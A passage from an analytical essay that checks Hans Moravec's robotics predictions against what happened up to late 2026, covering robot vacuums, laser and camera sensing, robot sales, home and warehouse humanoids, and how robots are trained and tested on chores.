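Moravec sketched his self-emptying vacuum cleaner in the 1999 proposal and described it again in 2003. In his 2002 letter, he mentioned that the German company Kärcher already had a small prototype that recharged and emptied itself at a docking station, but the home robots of the time had no map.

| Predicted feature | Early product | On sale |
|---|---|---|
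| Recharges and empties itself | Kärcher RC 3000 | about 2003 |
| Cleans on a schedule while people are out | Roomba Scheduler | 2005 |
| Maps the rooms it cleans | Neato XV-11 | 2010 |
| Remembers the home and empties itself | Roomba i7+ | 2018 |

The XV-11, which cost about $400, was one of the first vacuum cleaners to map a room and clean it in straight rows. It also recharged itself and ran on a timer. Moravec had allowed ten years for such a machine to reach consumer prices, and three years before that deadline the XV-11 did most of what he had described. But it made a new map every time it cleaned, and its owner had to empty it. iRobot's first mapping model, the $900 Roomba 980, followed in 2015 and navigated with a single camera. The Roomba i7+ kept its map between cleanings and emptied itself into a bag in its dock. It was probably the first widely sold machine to match Moravec's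 whole description, five years after his deadline.

These vacuum cleaners also showed that flat maps were good enough for a mass market. Moravec had rejected such maps because they could not meet the six-month standard, but navigation failures mattered less in homes than in factories. If a vacuum cleaner gets stuck under a sofa, its owner can free it in a few seconds.

### Lasers and cameras

Moravec expected cameras to be cheaper than laser scanners. In 2003 he thought Sick's $5,000 laser scanner would get cheaper only slowly, because it was a complicated precision instrument. Seven years later, Neato was selling a whole vacuum cleaner with a spinning laser scanner for less than a tenth of that price. The scanner's designers had reported in 2008 that it cost under $30 to build.

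Neato's scanner was so cheap because it didn't need the very fast electronics that the Sick scanner used to time a pulse of light to an object and back. It shone a laser spot on the object and used a small image sensor, mounted to one side, to work out the distance from the spot's position in the image. Moravec had correctly predicted that image sensors would become cheap, but he did not foresee that they would make laser scanners cheap as well.

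Moravec was right that three-dimensional sensing would become cheap enough for consumers. Microsoft's Kinect, a $150 game accessory released in 2010, measured depth by projecting a pattern of infrared dots and viewing it with a camera. Moravec had proposed much the same method in 1999, when he planned to project textured infrared light onto blank walls so that his cameras would have features to match. Robot vacuum cleaners still did without dense three-dimensional maps for years, because a flat map was enough for cleaning floors.

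iRobot stayed with cameras until March 2025, when it introduced Roombas with laser scanners. Chinese manufacturers such as Roborock had by then taken much of its market with laser-guided machines. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by Picea, the Chinese company that built most of its robots. The choice of cameras was at most one cause, because iRobot also had heavy debts, faced American tariffs and had lost a planned sale to Amazon in 2024 after European regulators objected. Still, Moravec's sequence relied on profits from vacuum cleaners to pay for models with arms, and the company that had made robot vacuum cleaners popular ran out of money.

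Warehouse robots now use the two kinds of sensor together. In 2015 Seegrid's chief executive was still telling Levin that laser scanners were expensive and had moving parts. Yet the company's trucks carried laser sensors that stopped them when a person came too close, according to TribLive's *Findlay warehouse automator Seegrid goes from financial dire straits to banner year*. In 2020 Seegrid bought Box Robotics, a start-up developing three-dimensional laser mapping for warehouses, and one of Box Robotics' founders now runs Seegrid's engineering.

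Cameras are still used for navigation, as in a warehouse platform that the Swiss company ABB launched in July 2026 (Automation World, *ABB Robotics Launches Platform that Extends AI-Powered Visual Technology*, 2026). Chen (2026), in *How to choose the right perception for mobile robots*, treats three-dimensional lasers, depth cameras and a combination of the two as options for different jobs.

### How many robots companies sell

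Companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots and 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). These figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers, not the whole industry. The federation strongly discourages comparing its annual reports because the sample changes each year.

The transport figure covers more than the robots Moravec had in mind, since it does not separate vehicles that need a prepared route from those that do not. But the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) gives autonomous mobile robots, the industry's name for vehicles that navigate without wires or markers, as an example of a mature market in which sales have grown strongly for many years. In 2002 Moravec described a market for guided vehicles that had stayed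 at about 1,000 a year for two decades. Even allowing for the different definitions, his forecast that easier installation would expand the market looks correct.

Far more robots go to homes. In the federation's 2024 data, 97 percent of consumer robots were for domestic tasks, mainly cleaning floors and mowing lawns. Some are still simple machines without maps, and many replace older robots. If two-thirds of the consumer robots sold in 2025 went to homes that had none, sales at that rate would put robots in another 100 million homes in a little over four years. Moravec set no date for his forecast of "hundreds of millions of homes," which now seems reasonable for robots that clean floors.

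## General-purpose robots that can do chores

Moravec expected vacuum cleaners with arms to develop, perhaps by 2020, into universal robots able to do almost any simple chore. Each time a robot proved too weak or clumsy for a job customers wanted done, its maker would have a reason to improve it.

Nobody had built a universal robot by 2020. By late 2026 robots could do a wide range of chores, but not reliably, and often only with a person's help.

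### What existed in 2020

The closest thing to a universal robot was the PR2, which Willow Garage, a Californian research company, had released ten years earlier, in 2010. It was roughly as tall as a person, had two arms, rolled on wheels and cost $400,000. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed one to fold towels it had never seen before. It folded all 50 towels in their test but took almost 25 minutes per towel. Each new chore required its own research project. Willow Garage closed in 2014.

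The newer machines did less, and none came with programs for more than a few jobs. Agility Robotics began selling Digit, a two-legged robot for carrying packages, in 2020, and Ford took the first two for research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was testing one-armed wheeled robots that sorted the trash in its offices.

### Vacuum cleaners with arms

Roborock put the first mass-market vacuum cleaner with an arm, the Saros Z70, on sale in May 2025 for about $2,600. The arm unfolds from the top of the machine and can lift about 300 grams, enough for a sock or a light slipper. In 2000 Moravec had expected household robots with arms in 2015, so the Z70 came ten years late. He had expected universal robots to follow in 2020, five years before the Z70 went on sale.

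Humanoids are robots shaped roughly like people that can work in places made for people. Most companies that make them did not start in the vacuum business. Agility came out of Oregon State University and Boston Dynamics out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tesla makes cars, and Unitree started with four-legged robots. MagicLab is an exception, having grown out of the Chinese vacuum maker Dreame.

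Moravec expected sales of each kind of robot to pay for the next, but investors have paid for most of the work on humanoids. *Physical Learning for Robotics* (Posa, 2025) attributes this investment to a single idea, that large amounts of data and machine learning will do for physical skills what they did for language. Agility raised about $465 million when it joined the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' investment newsletter, *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), Agility's revenue for the first half of that year was $174,362, with no robot sales.

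### Humanoids in late 2026

Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimeters) for commercial and professional use in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics found that most applications were still specialized and often required a person to control the robot remotely. In Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said many of the robots were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought them, or companies were using them to collect training data. Carmakers, among the first industrial customers, each had fewer than a hundred in their plants.

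The federation leaves out consumer humanoids. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, put the worldwide total for 2025 at about 20,000 humanoids. He thought only a few thousand were actually working and that customers had bought most of the others for entertainment.

The product closest to Moravec's universal robot is NEO, a humanoid for the home from the Norwegian-founded company 1X. It is five and a half feet tall, and Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reported that customers could rent it for $499 a month, for at least six months, instead of buying it. According to The Robot Report, 1X promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For chores NEO couldn't do, the owner could book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which would also help train it.

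1X has opened a California factory that can build 10,000 home humanoid robots in its first year, according to The Next Web (*OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*). The company planned to deliver the first of its NEO robots to private customers by the end of 2026, heise online reported (*1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*). In October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра still described NEO as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*).

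1X does not seem to have published the share of chores that NEO completes without an operator, and there are no well-known independent tests. That share matters more than the number of robots delivered, because if it is low, 1X is selling housekeeping done by remote operators, which Moravec did not predict.

NEO's main rivals are aimed at factories and warehouses first. Agility has commitments from nine facilities, but only one customer has confirmed using the robots, and Agility's flagship customer has three. Its largest order, from a related party, is for 1,000 robots at a total of $300 million, or $300,000 each. Tesla has started producing its Optimus humanoid in California and could ship to customers in 2027, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026).

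### How robots learn chores

Moravec expected programmers to write the chore programs for the first universal robots. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robot AI company Physical Intelligence, explains why that approach failed. It argues that people cannot write down how to hold a pencil or wipe a pan because they do not consciously know. The knowledge is also missing from the text that language models learn from, since nobody needs to post instructions for moving an arm.

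Developers now teach robots chores by demonstration. An operator guides the robot's arms through a chore, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. The developers then train a neural network to predict the operator's next movements from the images and a written instruction. They usually start with a network already trained on text and pictures, so it can often recognize objects such as teapots before it learns to control an arm. Roboticists call the result a vision-language-action model.

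*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind that Physical Intelligence completed in April 2026. The model plans 50 small movements at a time, which take one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and then the model plans again from new images. It therefore has a chance to correct any mistake in its plan within half a second.

The training data for π0.7 include clumsy demonstrations and outright failures. A robot that simply imitated the data would copy these too, so each recording is labeled with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is used, the developers ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. In a test on folding laundry, adding lower-quality demonstrations could make the model worse without the labels, but with them it kept improving.

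Robots also learn from reward, as Moravec expected of his second generation. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a model trained with reinforcement learning, which favors actions that lead to success. The training made the company's robots faster and more reliable at real tasks. The company then trained π0.7 on recordings of specialist π*0.6 models at work. π0.7 matched them at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and was faster at the last two.

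Moravec expected third-generation robots to rehearse their actions in simulation, and π0.7 does something like this. A second network can generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for example with the fridge door open, and the robot moves to make the scene match. Moravec thought thousands of programmers would have to build such simulators, but this network learned mostly from existing images and videos. 1X uses a video model similarly in NEO. In a press release, 1X (2026) said that the model lets the robot attempt tasks with objects and in places it has never encountered, which is a much weaker claim than saying the robot can complete them.

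### Tests in unfamiliar places

A universal robot has to work in homes its makers have never seen. Physical Intelligence tested this in *π0.5* (2025), using wheeled robots with two arms. The training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in about 100 homes. The company then took the robots to three new homes and told them to put dishes in the sink, clothes in the laundry basket or loose items in a drawer. Each chore took two to five minutes and was tried ten times, and the robots mostly succeeded.

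The same study measured how much training in more homes helped. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations and tested them on a few simple chores in unfamiliar mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves.

The 2026 model was given longer and less familiar tasks. In four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, it followed sequences of three to six instructions for tidying, moving drawers and doors, and wiping up spills. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 percent for tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80 percent for new tasks or for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them.

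One of those tasks was folding a T-shirt with a pair of large industrial arms, for which the company had no laundry data. Ten of its most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms, also tried it. They succeeded in 80.6 percent of their attempts, and the model succeeded in 80 percent.

The model could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only that instruction. It could do much of the job when a person talked it through the steps, such as picking up the potato and opening the air fryer. The researchers then used the recorded instructions to train a planning model to take the person's place, and the robot did about as well. Moravec had pictured owners training a robot by saying "good" or "bad", which would give the robot far less information than step-by-step instructions.

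Physical Intelligence chose the chores and ran all these tests on its own models. In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), hired operators made up the tasks at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Each operator set a task with whatever objects were at hand, then watched two models attempt it in turn on the same robot, without knowing which model was which. The researchers collected 5,699 such comparisons in September and October 2026.

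The results were much worse. Models completed 30.7 percent of the tasks that operators rated easiest, from 1 to 4 on a ten-point scale, and 0.4 percent of those rated 9 or 10. No model succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any task category, such as stacking things or handling cloth. The study included π0.5 but not π0.7, and some of its robots were cheap single arms, so it does not contradict the company's figures. It is a better guide to how the models perform on chores chosen by someone other than the developer.

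Nguyen and colleagues also gave each specialized model 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded where it would be tested. This is the nearest modern equivalent to loading one of Moravec's chore programs, and it worked far better. The best model averaged 82 percent success on one type of robot arm, 84 percent on a second and 94 percent on a two-armed robot whose tasks included sweeping with a dustpan and opening a drawer and a microwave. On the only humanoid in the study, Unitree's G1, no model completed any of the five tasks.

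Even a 94 percent success rate is far from Moravec's six-month standard. A robot that did ten chores a day at that rate would fail about every other day. Some businesses can make up the difference with remote help. One company uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold laundry in homes and laundromats. Its remote specialists step in when a robot needs help, and the company counts their interventions to measure progress.

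### Reasoning came first

Moravec is best known for an observation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, now called Moravec's paradox. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. The paradox has held up well. Speakers at a conference in December 2025 said that many humanoids that could do backflips still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water (Fortune, 2025).

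Moravec put abstract reasoning in the last of his four generations of robots. He thought that the symbols in a reasoning program meant nothing until a person interpreted them, so reasoning would become generally useful only when a robot's simulator could connect the symbols to real things. Language models, however, learned a great deal about real things from text and pictures. By 2025 they could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at a gold-medal level, but robots still could not reliably wash a pan.

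| Ability | Moravec's date (2003) | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does almost any simple chore from a program | 2020 | Not dependable, and training has largely replaced hand-written programs |
| Learns from reward | 2033 | In use, mostly during training by the developer |
| Learns by imitation and rehearses in simulation | 2043 | Imitation is the main method, and some robots use predicted images |
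| Reasons abstractly | 2053 | Well established in language models, which need no robot |

The abilities in the lower rows arrived early, but in a weaker form than Moravec described. Today's robots do most of their learning before they are sold rather than in their owners' homes. The images they use for planning show the scene but not what the owner wants.

Reasoning may now help robots do chores. The *RoboColosseum* tests included three general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, that no one had specially trained for the robots used. In 901 direct comparisons with models built to control robots, the general-purpose models got further with the task 394 times and less far 265 times, and the rest were ties. Moravec expected reasoning to be added to robots that could already do chores, but it could instead become one of the ways robots learn to do them.

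### Hands and touch

Moravec's forecast also assumed that engineers could already build adequate robot bodies. Teleoperation is a fair test of this, because if a person can do a chore by remotely controlling a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that chore. Operators regularly fold laundry and make sandwiches using robots with simple two-fingered grippers. Moravec was therefore right that engineers could build bodies adequate for many household chores, though few households could have afforded a PR2.

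Some chores do need better hands. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household challenges for humanoids, from opening a door to buttoning a dress shirt and hanging it up. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, with an average success rate of 52 percent. Most took less than nine hours of new training data per task. The company judged the dress shirt task physically impossible because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, and its robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool.

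Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, thinks the larger problem is touch. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies would not give robots human dexterity by training them on videos and demonstrations that don't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, and Brooks pointed to experiments in which people with numbed fingertips had great trouble striking a match. He thinks speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers already had good ways to capture sound and pictures, but that they have nothing comparable for touch.

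Holson, who works at Brooks's company Robust AI, had also expected touch to matter, and thought robots would need force sensing to turn a key or spread peanut butter. He said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on vision alone. Physical Intelligence's robots have cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the cameras show the knife bending and the bread giving way, and the model can learn to judge the force from those images.

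Hardware makers are meanwhile giving robots a sense of touch. The hands that 1X introduced for NEO in July 2026 can sense how hard they are gripping and have 25 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. They can assemble LEGO and close zippers, according to *Робот NEO от 1X получил новые суперчувствительные кисти с 25 степенями свободы* (Darth Sahara, 2026). *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) cautions that NEO would still need reliable autonomy before such hands were much use for everyday chores.

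Brooks was writing about human-level dexterity, so a robot that succeeds half the time with a knife and a jar does not refute him. But Moravec's universal robot needed only enough dexterity for simple chores, and cameras seem to be enough for many of those. Touch may matter more for reliability, since a robot that can feel a glass slipping has a better chance of catching it.

Legs are less useful for chores. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head, because a humanoid falls over if it loses power and can hit someone hard while trying to keep its balance. Moravec also favored wheels, mainly because they cost less.

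Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. He now says they are at least six years away, which would mean about 2032 at the earliest. He considers reliability and safety the main obstacles. A robot that can handle one sock on one table may fail with a different sock under different lighting, and he estimates that each step toward handling such changes takes about ten times as much data.
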